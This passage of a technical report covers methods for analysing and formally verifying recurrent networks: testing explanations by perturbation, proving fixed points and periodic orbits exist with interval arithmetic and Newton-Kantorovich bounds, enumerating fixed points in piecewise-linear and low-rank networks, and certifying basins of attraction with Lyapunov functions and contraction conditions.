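Analysts can attribute a feature to the task if it recurs across random seeds, architectures, activation functions and network sizes. Examples include the eight attractors of the three-bit memory, the oscillating mode of the sine generator and the slow ring that holds an angle. The evidence still covers only networks trained in a certain way, so the report should name the training method. If a task has several solutions, reporting the fraction of networks that use each is more informative than describing only one.

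The number of networks also matters. If 10 independently trained networks all share a feature, up to 26 percent of such networks could still lack it, at 95 percent confidence. If 50 networks all share it, the limit is about 6 percent. Yamaguti and Nakamura found several internal structures behind the same rhythm-switching behavior, and they consider multiple independent runs essential for separating robust features from accidents of one run.

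Other features are specific to the individual network unless a comparison shows otherwise. These include the number and positions of fixed points along a slow curve or surface, redundant saddles, the exact eigenvalues near 1, and the geometry of the states. A safety proof may depend on these details because they determine where the state goes in the long run. The proof has to establish them for the weights in use, and developers have to recheck it when those weights change.

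### Testing an explanation by changing the state

A feature that recurs in every network may still play no part in the computation. To test whether it does, analysts can change the state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Measuring the amount of activity along a direction is not a substitute for this test, because in the low-activity networks of Qian and Pehlevan, the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output.

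The non-normal Jacobian with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8) shows how this can happen. Suppose the first unit is the output and an input sets the state to (0, 1). From this initial state through step six, the first unit's summed squared activity is about eleven times the second's. But displacing the second unit by 1 at the start changes the output six steps later by 2.69, compared with 0.53 for the same displacement of the first unit.

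The right test depends on the explanation:

- If a slow mode stores a value, moving the state along r should change the output lastingly, while a displacement δ with ℓᵀδ = 0 should fade. Random displacements of the same length provide a control.
- If a saddle lies on the border between two memories, starting the network just to either side of that border should lead to different attractors. Varying the strength of an input pulse, as Sussillo and Barak did, also tests whether the network passes near the saddle during a switch.
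- If a set of directions supports one ability, removing the state's component along them at every step should impair that ability and leave others intact. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo confirmed their account of words such as "not" in this way.

A perturbation test has to intervene on the network itself. Maheswaranathan and colleagues counted the modes needed for integration by setting eigenvalues to zero in the linear approximation, which shows how many modes the approximation needs but not how the network would behave without them. Displacements of the state should also be no larger than its normal variation, because a larger one can move the state to a region the network never visits during the task, where a different mechanism may operate.

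## Proving that fixed points exist and that none is missing

A numerical search returns states where the network moves very little. A safety proof has to show that a true fixed point lies close to each of these states, and it may also have to show that there are no other fixed points. Even a careful search can miss some. Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points in their flip-flop network but missed at least seven. Proving that a fixed point exists takes little computation, even for large networks, but proving that none is missing takes a great deal unless the network has a special structure.

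### Interval arithmetic

Computers round almost every number they handle, so an ordinary calculation can't prove that a quantity is exactly zero or even that it is positive. In interval arithmetic, the computer works with intervals instead of single numbers. After each operation it rounds the interval's lower end down and its upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis* (Rychlik, 2026) describes Oscar Lanford's 1982 proof of a conjecture about the onset of chaos as the founding example of this kind of proof.

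The same arithmetic can be applied to a range of states at once. In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), the interval from 0.957 to 0.958 maps to an interval from about 0.9574 to 0.9576, which lies inside the first. A continuous map that takes an interval into itself must have a fixed point there, so this proves that the attractor exists. The argument doesn't work for the repeller at zero, because the interval from −0.001 to 0.001 maps to one about twice as wide. It also fails at saddles, because the map stretches ranges of states along their unstable directions.

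Intervals also tend to become too wide over many steps. Suppose a map rotates the plane by 45 degrees. We start with an upright square, and after each step we enclose the result in an upright box, which the next step rotates. Rotation doesn't change the size of the original square, but each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, so after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times too wide. This is called the wrapping effect, and it makes long simulations hard to turn into proofs.

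### The Newton-Kantorovich test

A different test works for every type of isolated fixed point. Write the fixed-point condition as G(h) = 0, where G(h) = h − F(h, u), and let DG be the matrix of first derivatives of G, which is I − J. Take the numerical fixed point h̄ and a matrix A that approximates the inverse of DG(h̄). In the version that Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, use, the computer finds three upper bounds:

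- Y bounds |A G(h̄)|, which estimates the distance from h̄ to the true fixed point.
- Z₀ bounds ‖I − A DG(h̄)‖, which measures the error in the approximate inverse.
- Z₂ bounds ‖A(DG(h) − DG(h̄))‖ for every h within a chosen distance r* of h̄, which measures how much the derivative changes nearby.

The size of a vector here is its largest absolute entry, and the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. If Z₀ + Z₂ is below 1 and

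Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r*

then the network has exactly one fixed point within r* of h̄, and its distance from h̄ is at most the number on the left.

The proof uses the map T(h) = h − A G(h), a form of Newton's method that keeps the same matrix at every step. A state is a fixed point of T exactly when it is a fixed point of the network. Within r* of h̄, T multiplies the distance between any two states by at most Z₀ + Z₂, and it moves h̄ by at most Y. T therefore maps a ball around h̄ into itself and shrinks all distances inside it, and any map that does this has exactly one fixed point in the ball. Only T has to shrink distances, so the test also works at saddles and repellers, where the network expands some of them.

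For the one-unit network with h̄ = 0.9575 and A = 1.2, the computed value of tanh(2h̄) is 0.9575034, so Y is about 0.000004. The slope of G at h̄ is 0.8336, which makes Z₀ about 0.00035. With r* = 0.01, Z₂ is about 0.008. The test passes easily, which proves that one fixed point lies within 0.0000041 of 0.9575 and no other lies within 0.01.

A larger r* excludes more of the state space. With r* = 0.5, Z₂ rises to 0.944 and the test still passes, so no other fixed point lies between 0.4575 and 1.4575. For the fixed point at zero, with A = −1, both Y and Z₀ are zero, and the test passes for r* up to about 0.44.

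Hénot and Takayasu (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems*, divide the proof into four steps: write the problem as an equation, solve it approximately, invert the derivative approximately, and compute the bounds. Only the last step needs interval arithmetic. They apply the procedure to a system of three differential equations and prove that a fixed point lies within about 10⁻¹⁶ of their numerical approximation.

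They then treat each eigenvalue and its eigenvector as the unknowns of another equation and apply the same test, which proves that two of the fixed points are saddles. Finally, they prove that a trajectory runs from one saddle to the other. For the flip-flop network, Sussillo and Barak had only simulations as evidence of such connections.

The existence test isn't much harder for large networks, and most of the computation is inverting one matrix. In a network of 1,000 tanh units with random weights of standard deviation 1/√1000, the absolute weights into any one unit sum to at most about 27. Since the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77, Z₂ is at most 0.77 × 27² × ‖A‖ × r*. If ‖A‖ is 100 and r* is 0.00001, this bound is 0.56. A search that reaches q near 10⁻³⁰, as Sussillo and Barak's did, leaves a step of about 10⁻¹⁵, so Y is around 10⁻¹³. The test would pass even if rounding errors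 made Y a thousand times larger.

The test is harder to pass along memory directions. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ and curvature M, it can pass only if the step at h̄ is smaller than about (1 − λ)²/(4M). When M is 0.5, this limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵ for λ = 0.99 but only 5 × 10⁻⁹ for λ = 0.9999. On a true continuum of fixed points, the test can never pass because no fixed point is isolated. It also correctly fails at a ghost, where there is no fixed point. Proving that a slow surface exists requires a different kind of theorem, such as Fenichel's.

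### Excluding the rest of the state space

To prove that a list of fixed points is complete, we have to rule out every other state. For a tanh network, we only need to search the region where every unit lies between −1 and 1, because every state is in it after one step. The standard approach is to divide this region into boxes and compute an interval enclosure of each box's image under the map. If the enclosure doesn't overlap the box, the box contains no fixed point and we discard it. We split the remaining boxes further or cover them with the uniqueness regions from the Newton-Kantorovich test.

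For the one-unit network, we can divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 boxes of width 0.1. The box from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, maps to values above 0.76, so it cannot contain a fixed point. This reasoning rules out 14 boxes. The remaining six cover the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and the two ends, below −0.9 and above 0.9. The tests above, repeated at −0.9575, show that each of these three parts contains exactly one fixed point, which proves that the unit has exactly three.

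The same grid has 400 boxes for two units and about 10 trillion for ten. For ten uncoupled copies of the unit, about 60 million boxes would remain after the first pass. A program can save work by starting with large boxes and splitting only the undecided ones, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of units. For the smallest DreamerV3 model, which has 1,024 recurrent units, halving each unit's range once would give about 10³⁰⁸ boxes.

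Connections between units make this worse. In the random network of 1,000 units, the absolute weights into a typical unit sum to about 25, so the unit's total input can vary by about 2.5 within a box of width 0.1. This covers much of the range over which tanh changes, so the image of the box is too wide to exclude anything. Larger networks therefore need smaller boxes as well as more of them.

The number of boxes can grow quickly even in two dimensions, as it does in a proof by Rychlik that has a different aim. He follows a small square of starting states until a repeating cycle captures them all. His program has 512 boxes after the first step, 9,752 after the fourth, and none after the seventh.

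The example also shows that rigorous interval arithmetic doesn't guarantee a proof. The printed program counts a box as captured if the midpoint of its image in one coordinate and the lower end in the other are close to the cycle, without checking that the whole image is. A box could pass while some of its states remain outside the region near the cycle, so the program as printed does not establish the result.

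### Solving one linear system per region

Piecewise-linear networks don't need this subdivision. Their units are usually ReLUs, which output the larger of their input and zero. A common form is

h(t+1) = Λh(t) + W max(h(t), 0) + b

where Λ is a diagonal matrix. Once we know which entries of h are positive, the map is linear plus a constant. Let D be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each positive entry and 0 for the others. The only candidate for a fixed point in that region is

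h* = (I − Λ − WD)⁻¹b

provided that the inverse exists. If the signs of h* match D, the candidate is a real fixed point. If they don't, it lies outside the region where the formula applies, and we call it virtual. Solving the system for every D gives a complete list.

The two-unit memory of Ságodi and colleagues has four regions, depending on which units receive positive input. When the weights are −1.01, the four candidates are:

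| Units receiving positive input | Candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both | (0.4975, 0.4975) | real |
| first only | (1, 0) | real |
| second only | (0, 1) | real |
| neither | (0, 0) | virtual, since both units would receive an input of 1 |

This proves that the network has exactly three fixed points. With weights of −0.99, the second and third candidates also become virtual, because the unit assumed to be silent would receive an input of 0.01. With weights of exactly −1, the fixed points form a line and the matrix for the first region has no inverse.

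A network with N ReLU units has up to 2ᴺ regions. This is about a million for 20 units, which a computer can handle, but about 10³⁰ for 100 units. When a candidate lies very close to a border, the computer also has to check the signs with interval arithmetic, since a rounding error could otherwise change the result.

### Low-rank networks

Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, show that most of these regions are irrelevant when the recurrent weight matrix has low rank. The rank R is the number of independent directions in which the recurrent connections can push the state. For a network of the form

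ẋ = −x + Wφ(x)

every fixed point satisfies x = Wφ(x), so it lies in the R-dimensional space that W can reach. We lose no fixed points by searching only this space.

Each ReLU unit switches on or off at a threshold, which cuts the R-dimensional space along a flat surface: a line if R is 2, a plane if R is 3. N such cuts can divide the space into at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,R)

regions, where C(N,r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For a fixed rank, this grows like Nᴿ instead of 2ᴺ. Each region requires solving a system of only R equations.

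| Units | Regions, general network | Regions, rank 2 | Regions, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 21,700 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 5,051 | about 79 million |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 500,501 | about 8 trillion |

The method is therefore practical for large networks of rank 2 or 3, but much less so at rank 5. Such low ranks can be enough for neuroscience data. Pals and colleagues fitted a rank-3 network to recordings from 64 scalp electrodes, and it reproduced the signals about as well as an earlier 16-dimensional model.

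Low rank also makes completeness proofs more feasible for smooth networks. A rank-2 tanh network can be reduced to two dimensions in the same way, so we would subdivide a two-dimensional region into boxes, however many units the network has. But a developer usually has to impose low rank during training. An ordinary trained network may not have it, and replacing its weights with a low-rank approximation can change the fixed points.

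### A faster search without a guarantee

For networks with too many regions to enumerate, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, developed a heuristic called SCYFI, short for "searcher for cycles and fixed points". To find fixed points, it works as follows:

1. Pick a region at random and solve its linear system.
2. If the solution lies in that region, record it as a fixed point and start again.
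3. Otherwise, move to the region where the solution actually lies and solve that region's system.
4. After a set number of unsuccessful moves, restart from a new random region.

Each move is a step of Newton's method, which for a piecewise-linear network gives the exact fixed point once it reaches a region that contains one. In the two-unit memory with weights of −0.99, a search that starts in the region where neither unit receives positive input gets the virtual solution (0, 0). Both units would receive positive input at that point, so the search moves to the region where both do and finds the only fixed point. With weights of −1.01, the same search finds only the saddle and must be restarted in other regions to find the two attractors.

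Eisenmann and colleagues show that SCYFI almost surely converges if the number of restarts is large enough, since it eventually starts from every region. They don't show how many restarts are enough, so we can't prove from a finite run that its list is complete. They also prove a stronger result about its speed under certain conditions on the network's parameters. Outside those conditions, the evidence for its speed is numerical.

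Eisenmann and colleagues built networks with one known fixed point and counted how many regions SCYFI had to visit to find it. In scenarios they considered reasonable, this number grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units. By comparison, a random search without repeats through the roughly one million regions of a 20-unit network would need about 524,000 attempts on average. But these tests only measured the time to find a single fixed point, and finding all of them can take much longer.

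Pals and colleagues compared their exact method with SCYFI on a rank-2 network that stores an angle. Their method found all 17 of the network's fixed points. With the same number of matrix inversions, SCYFI generally didn't find them all in 20 independent runs. They note that SCYFI's speed depends on the network's dynamics and that it can in theory be faster than their method, but in some cases it didn't converge within the time they allowed. When the rank is too high for full enumeration, they suggest restricting SCYFI to the regions the network can reach.

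SCYFI's heuristic search is sometimes unnecessary. Eisenmann and colleagues applied it to a network trained on a neuron's voltage, with six state variables and 20 hidden ReLU units, and counted 2²⁰ regions. But if each hidden unit has one threshold, the 20 thresholds divide the six-dimensional state space into at most 60,460 regions. A computer could solve the linear system for each region and prove that the list of fixed points is complete.

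### Continuous time

Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the approach to differential equations. Within each region, the network follows

ḣ = W_D h + b

where W_D is the region's matrix. The candidate fixed point is −W_D⁻¹b, and it is again real if it lies in its own region and virtual if it doesn't. SCYFI needs only this change of formula.

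These networks can mix ReLU units with linear ones, and only the ReLU units create regions. A network that Brändle and colleagues trained on recordings from a cortical neuron had 25 state variables but only six ReLU units, so solving 64 linear systems gives a complete list of its fixed points. Limiting the number of ReLU units may be the simplest way to make completeness provable. Brändle and colleagues also cite evidence that a few regions can be enough for chaotic systems and various cognitive tasks.

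The neuron model had a stable fixed point and a cycle corresponding to repeated spiking. To find such a cycle, Brändle and colleagues solve for the state at which it crosses one border and the time it spends in each region. They call the resulting location exact because the equations contain no approximation. But they solve the equations with an ordinary numerical solver, so proving that the cycle exists would still require something like the Newton-Kantorovich test.

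### Cycles can be missing from a complete list of fixed points

A network can have an attractor that isn't a fixed point. Take the single ReLU unit

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) − 4 max(h(t), 0) + 1

The unit has two regions. The candidate in the positive region is 0.222, which is a real fixed point, but the slope there is −3.5, so it repels. The candidate for the negative region is 2, which is virtual because it lies outside that region. The complete list of fixed points therefore contains one repeller and no attractor. Yet the unit has a stable cycle of three states, about 0.933, −2.267 and −0.133. The product of the slopes around the cycle is −0.875, so nearby states converge to it.

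Monfared and Durstewitz (2019), in *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps*, give explicit conditions for such cycles in a special class of networks with a single border. When the constant and the slope a on the negative side are both positive, a three-step cycle of this kind exists if the slope on the positive side is below −(a + 1)/a. For a = 0.5, this limit is −3, and the slope in the example is −3.5.

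A continuous one-dimensional map with a three-step cycle is chaotic and has cycles of every length, so nobody can list them all. SCYFI searches for cycles only up to a chosen length. The number of combinations of regions it has to search grows with that length and can reach about 2ᴺᵏ for a cycle of k steps in a network with N units.

### Periodic orbits in controlled machines

Cyranka and colleagues proved that cycles exist in systems controlled by trained networks. Their feedforward networks compute an action from the current measurements and keep no hidden state. The recurrence comes from the feedback loop between the network and a simulated machine whose equations are known.

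Cyranka and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards, to train one deep network to bring a pendulum upright and another to swing up a pole on a cart. They then fitted short formulas and a small network to each deep network's actions, and adjusted these fits to increase the reward. For the pendulum, they also studied a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published.

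Cyranka and colleagues tested these controllers by changing how the simulator approximates continuous time. The pendulum controllers had trained with a semi-implicit Euler scheme, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. The explicit Euler scheme updates both from the old state. The table gives the average return, or total reward, over 100 episodes, where zero would be perfect.

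| Pendulum controller | Semi-implicit, step 0.05 (training) | Explicit, step 0.05 | Semi-implicit, step 0.025 | Explicit, step 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Formula adjusted by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |
| Formula adjusted by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |

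Halving the time step roughly doubles the size of the deep network's return, probably because the same simulated time then contains twice as many rewards. Switching from the semi-implicit to the explicit scheme is more informative, because it makes little difference to the deep network but makes the formulas do several times worse at the training time step.

An evolutionary search for the worst trajectories helped explain why. For all three formulas, Cyranka and colleagues found periodic orbits that never bring the pendulum to rest upright, and proved that these orbits exist. The published formula has such an orbit under the explicit scheme at its original time step, and under both schemes at four smaller time steps. The formula adjusted by gradient has one even in the simulator used for training. The same search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network, but it found some starting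 states with returns far below average.

The worst return for one of the new formulas over 1,000 steps in the training simulator was −9,869.6. This is −1,000π², the return for a pendulum that hangs straight down the whole time. Both new formulas give zero torque in that position. An analyst could have found this fixed point by hand, but an average over random starting states gives little sign of it. The deep network's worst return in the same simulator was −426.4.

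Replacing a network with a simpler description can change how the controller behaves, even when its average performance is similar. In the training simulator, the published formula's average return is within one point of the deep network's, but its long-run behavior under small changes is very different. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but two simple machines are too few to support such a general claim well, and some of the cart-pole results don't fit it. For example, under the semi-implicit scheme, the 25-neuron network was proved to have a trajectory with a penalty of at least 2.68 million, compared with at least 377,000 for the formula.

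To prove that a cycle of m steps exists, Cyranka and colleagues treat all m states as unknowns. They require each state to map to the next and the last to map back to the first, allowing for full turns of the pendulum or pole. Any solution of these equations is a periodic orbit, and the Newton-Kantorovich test can prove that one exists. This reduces the wrapping effect because the computer never carries an interval through the whole cycle.

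Cyranka and colleagues used the method to prove that periodic orbits exist for the cart-pole's deep network under both schemes, at time steps equal to or slightly below 0.005 and 0.01. The network has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and they believe this is the first such proof for a deep network controller. The orbits are small oscillations that stay at least 0.036 away from the target, measured by the largest of the angle and the two velocities. For long trajectories that don't repeat, they couldn't prove the deep network's penalties because the intervals became too wide.

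The theorem proves that these orbits exist but not that they are stable. Cyranka and colleagues infer stability because their search found the orbits by simulation, which is reasonable evidence but not a proof. For a smooth system, they could prove stability by bounding the eigenvalues of the map over one full cycle.

The deep network has 700 hidden units, but the cart-pole's state has only four dimensions: the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In a recurrent network, every unit's value is part of the state. A 39-step cycle therefore has 156 unknowns for the cart-pole but nearly 40,000 for a recurrent network with 1,024 units, and the approximate inverse would have about 1.6 billion entries. Current computers could handle a matrix of that size, particularly if the proof uses the fact that each state depends directly only on the previous one. Proving that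 there are no other cycles would be much harder.

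## Certifying the region from which states return to an attractor

Proving that an attractor exists shows that nearby states converge to it, but a safety argument also needs to know how near they have to be. The eigenvalues at the attractor can't provide the answer. For example, consider the map

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 0.5h(t)³/r²

A one-dimensional map can have fixed points at 0, r and −r, with an eigenvalue of 0.5 at 0 and a basin of attraction for 0 that runs from −r to r, for any r > 0. The basin can therefore be arbitrarily narrow or wide while the eigenvalue stays the same. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) makes the general point that the eigenvalue test establishes stability close to a fixed point but doesn't measure how far that stability extends.

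Analysts look for a certified region, a part of the basin in which they can prove convergence. It may not cover the whole basin.

### From a decreasing function to a certified region

The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V, which gives every state a number that works like a height above the attractor h*. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, use three conditions for a map, which have to hold in some region D around h*:

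- V(h*) = 0
- V(h) > 0 at every other state in D
- V(F(h)) ≤ (1 − ε)V(h) for every h in D, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1

The state could leave D while V is falling, so these conditions alone don't certify D. We also need a level c such that the sublevel set of states with V(h) ≤ c lies in D. If h is in this set, the next state has a V of at most (1 − ε)c, so it is in the set too. After t steps, V is at most (1 − ε)ᵗc, so the state converges to h* as long as V is continuous and the set is closed and bounded.

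The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) shows why V must decrease throughout a sublevel set, except at the attractor, to certify that the set lies in the basin. Let V(h) = (h − 0.9575)², the squared distance to the positive attractor. From h = −2, V falls from 8.75 to 3.83 in one step, yet the network converges to the negative attractor. The sublevel set for c = 8.75 also contains the states between −0.9575 and 0, where V rises.

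### Two certificates for the one-unit network

Contraction means that any two states in a region move closer together at every step. The one-unit network's map contracts where its slope is below 1, which for positive states means those above 0.4407. The map takes every state above 0.4407 to one above 0.7071, so states that start in this region stay there. After the first step, the slope is at most 0.42, so the distance between any two states falls by more than half at each step. The attractor is in this region, so every other state there converges to it.

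The certified region so far contains the states above 0.4407, but the true basin contains every state above 0. We can enlarge the certified region by adding its preimage, the states that enter it in one step. A state does so if tanh(2h) is above 0.4407, which lowers the limit to 0.237. Further expansions lower it to 0.121 and then 0.061, roughly halving it each time. After nine expansions in total, the region includes 0.001, but no finite number of expansions certifies the whole basin.

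The squared distance to the attractor, V, certifies a larger region than contraction does. Under the map h → tanh(2h), any positive h moves to a point between itself and the attractor, so V falls. We can therefore choose a sublevel set of V whose lower end is as close to 0 as we like. Contraction misses some of these states because it requires every pair of states to move closer together, while V only compares each state with the attractor. For instance, 0.1 and 0.2 map to 0.197 and 0.380, which are farther apart but both closer to the attractor.

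### A quadratic function from the Jacobian

For a larger network, the simplest candidate is V = δᵀPδ, where δ is the displacement from the attractor and P is the solution of

P − JᵀPJ = Q

Q can be any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, such as the identity. If all eigenvalues of J have modulus below 1, there is exactly one solution P, and the sublevel sets of V are ellipsoids around the attractor. In the linear system, V falls by δᵀQδ at every step. The nonlinear terms can cancel this decrease farther from the attractor, so we have to bound them.

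In one dimension, V is just a multiple of the squared distance. Using the curvature bound ½Mδ² with M = 3.08, the distance to the positive attractor falls whenever

0.166 + 1.54|δ| < 1

This certifies the states above 0.416. An exact check of the same function certified every state above 0, so this region is small because of the bound on the curvature.

Quadratic functions remain practical for networks with thousands of units, but the certified region may be tiny. Suppose the Jacobian of a tanh network has a largest singular value of 0.9, and its recurrent weight matrix W has a largest singular value of 2. For a displacement δ from the fixed point, the error bound 0.385|Wδ|² is then at most 1.54|δ|², so we can certify a ball of radius 0.065. If the network has 1,000 units and the displacement is spread evenly among them, each unit can move by only 0.002.

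ReLU networks have no curvature within a linear region, so any of these ellipsoids that fits inside the attractor's own linear region is certified. If the units switch at zero, the ellipsoid fits when

c < (h*ᵢ)² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ for every ReLU unit i

A single unit close to its threshold can therefore make the whole certified region small.

A quadratic Lyapunov function is sometimes enough to certify the region. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) used one in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* for a pendulum that a linear controller holds upright. They bounded how much the Jacobian changes away from the upright state. The resulting quantity had to stay below 0.9999, and its maximum is about 0.98. A solver took less than a millisecond to confirm that the quantity stays below the limit for every state, so the controller brings this pendulum upright from any starting state.

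### Learned functions and solvers

If the ellipsoid is too small, analysts can train a neural network to be the Lyapunov function. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so a solver has to check all the others. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for a state that violates a condition, and it proves the condition if it shows that no such state exists. Liu and colleagues use dReal, as do Bechihi and Kapnopoulos. It uses interval arithmetic to handle functions such as tanh.

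Liu and colleagues train the network to satisfy an equation due to Vladimir Zubov, so that the certified region is nearly as large as the basin. The equation's solution W is 0 at the attractor and rises to 1 at the edge of the basin, so the basin is exactly the set where W is below 1. For the differential equation ẋ = −x + x³, one solution is W = x², which gives the correct basin, from −1 to 1. Liu, Meng and colleagues state the theorem in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) for any closed and bounded attracting set, so it also applies to cycles.

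A similar construction works for maps. We can define V as the sum of the squared distances to the attractor over all future steps, which is finite in the basin and infinite outside it. In the one-unit network, halving a small positive starting state adds about one step near 0, which adds about 0.92 to V, so V grows without limit as the starting state approaches the basin's border at 0.

Solvers have trouble close to the attractor, where V and its decrease are both nearly zero. Because dReal allows for numerical error, it reports violations there that aren't real. Some earlier studies left out a small ball around the attractor, so they didn't prove that states converge all the way. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos choose the quadratic part of their function so that they can prove by hand that V decreases in this ball. In *LyZNet* (2024), Liu, Meng and colleagues describe a software tool that works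 outward from the attractor:

1. It certifies a small ellipsoid using the linearization.
2. It finds a larger ellipsoid from which every state reaches the first.
3. It finds a sublevel set of the neural function that lies inside the second ellipsoid.
4. It finds a larger sublevel set of the neural function from which every state reaches the previous one.

The last set is the certified region. The following times come from Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of physics-informed networks, which they ran on a laptop without a graphics processor.

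| System | State variables | Training time (seconds) | Verification time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffness 1 | 2 | 494 | 973 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffness 3 | 2 | 502 | 442 |
| Two-machine power system | 2 | 473 | 3,375 |
| 10-dimensional system | 10 | 92 | 356 |
| Network of Van der Pol oscillators | 20 | 27,342 | 46,611 |

For the single oscillators, which run in reversed time so that the origin attracts, the neural function certified 95.6 percent of the true basin at stiffness 1 and 85.1 percent at stiffness 3. A degree-six polynomial found by convex optimization certified 94.2 and 70.9 percent, so the neural function is most useful in the harder case, stiffness 3.

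All of these systems have known equations with only a few terms per variable. LyZNet can also split a large system into small subsystems and check them separately, which is easiest when each variable depends on only a few others. A densely connected recurrent network has no obvious subsystems. Even for these systems with known equations, the solver limited the size of the Lyapunov network, and Liu and colleagues found that two hidden layers of up to 30 neurons gave a good balance.

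Bechihi and Kapnopoulos cover the candidate region with small cubes and use dReal to check that V decreases in each one. But the union of these cubes isn't generally a sublevel set of V, so a state in an outer cube could leave the union while V is falling. Strictly, the check certifies only a sublevel set that fits inside the union.

### When the dynamics are themselves a neural network

Wang and colleagues address a case closer to a world model. Their dynamics, controller and Lyapunov function are all networks with leaky ReLU units, which have one slope for positive inputs and a smaller one for negative inputs. The quantity

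V(F(h)) − (1 − ε)V(h)

is therefore piecewise linear, and they can find its maximum exactly with a mixed-integer linear program. The program has a binary variable for each ReLU that records which slope applies. Solvers for such programs generally use branch and bound. They fix some of the binary variables, compute the worst violation that the remaining choices could allow, and discard the branch if this shows that no violation is possible. If the maximum over D is zero, the decrease condition holds throughout D. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which Wang and colleagues use for further training.

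The Lyapunov network is built to be positive everywhere except at the equilibrium and to have nested sublevel sets, so only the decrease condition has to be checked. This halved the training time compared with an earlier method. The examples were an inverted pendulum, a path-following unicycle, a three-dimensional feedback system and a pole on a cart, which have two to four state variables.

Certifying a recurrent network that is already trained is harder. Wang and colleagues train the controller together with the Lyapunov function, so they can change the system until the proof works. They also shift the output of the dynamics network so that the chosen equilibrium is an exact fixed point. An analyst has to accept the trained weights and usually knows the fixed point only to within a small proved error. A recurrent network also has far more state variables. Even the smallest DreamerV3 model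 has 1,024 in its recurrent state.

### Contraction conditions on the weights

For large networks, deriving a condition from the weights alone takes much less computation. As before, the Jacobian of h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t)) is DW. The slopes in D lie between 0 and 1, so DW can't stretch any displacement by more than W does. If the largest singular value of W is below 1, the network contracts everywhere. This is an example of a sector condition, which replaces the exact activation function with limits on its slope.

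Measuring distance differently can make the condition easier to meet. Let P be a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and let δ be the difference between two states. If every eigenvalue of WᵀPW − P is negative, the network contracts in the distance √(δᵀPδ). Suppose W has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), as in the earlier example of temporary growth. Its largest singular value is 1.49, so the simple condition fails. If we count displacements of the second unit five times as much, so that P has diagonal entries 1 and 25, the weighted distance between any two states shrinks by at least 3 percent per step, even though the ordinary distance can grow for a while.

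The same approach can certify a region around one attractor in a network that doesn't contract everywhere. If no unit's slope exceeds s in a ball around the attractor, and s times the largest singular value of W is below 1, every state in the ball converges to the attractor. In a random network of 1,000 units with weights of standard deviation 1/√1000, the largest singular value is about 2. Every slope must then be below 0.5, so the test fails if even one unit is unsaturated, with an output between −0.71 and 0.71.

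Developers can also build contraction into the network. In 2021 Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced recurrent equilibrium networks, which are parameterized so that the network contracts whatever parameter values training produces. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine build large networks from small contracting ones, restricting the connections between them so that the whole network contracts. Both designs guarantee contraction, so developers don't have to search for a Lyapunov function after training.

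A network that contracts everywhere can't store anything permanently. Under constant input, two fixed points would stay the same distance apart, but contraction requires that distance to shrink, so there is only one fixed point and every state converges to it. The one-unit network contracts everywhere only if its weight is between −1 and 1, and then it can't store a bit.

A contracting network can still hold a memory for a limited time. If distances shrink by 1 percent per step, the memory fades with a time constant of about 100 steps, which may be enough for a short task. For permanent memory, the network has to contract in several separate regions, as the one-unit network does above 0.4407 and below −0.4407.

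### Tracing the boundaries between basins

In a network with several attractors, we can also look for the boundaries between their basins. These often consist of the stable manifolds of saddles. A saddle's stable manifold is the set of all states that converge to it. In two uncoupled copies of the one-unit network, the stable manifold of the saddle at (0.9575, 0) is the half-line where the second unit is 0 and the first is positive, and it separates two of the four basins.

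Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace these manifolds in piecewise-linear networks. Their algorithm starts from a saddle that a search such as SCYFI has located, and then works as follows:

1. Near the saddle, the stable manifold is flat, and the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of modulus below 1 span it.
2. The algorithm samples points on this flat piece and runs them backward into neighboring linear regions.
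3. In each new region, it fits a flat or curved surface to the points that arrive there.
4. It samples points on the new surfaces and repeats the process until it finds no new regions or reaches a set number of rounds.

Running a point backward depends on which linear region the previous state was in. The algorithm guesses a region, solves that region's linear system, and runs the network forward to check the answer. If the check fails, it tries other regions.

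Some of these steps are exact, apart from rounding errors, and others aren't:

| Part of the method | Basis |
|---|---|
| Flat piece close to the saddle | exact, from the eigenvectors |
| Each previous state that passes the forward check | exact, from a linear system |
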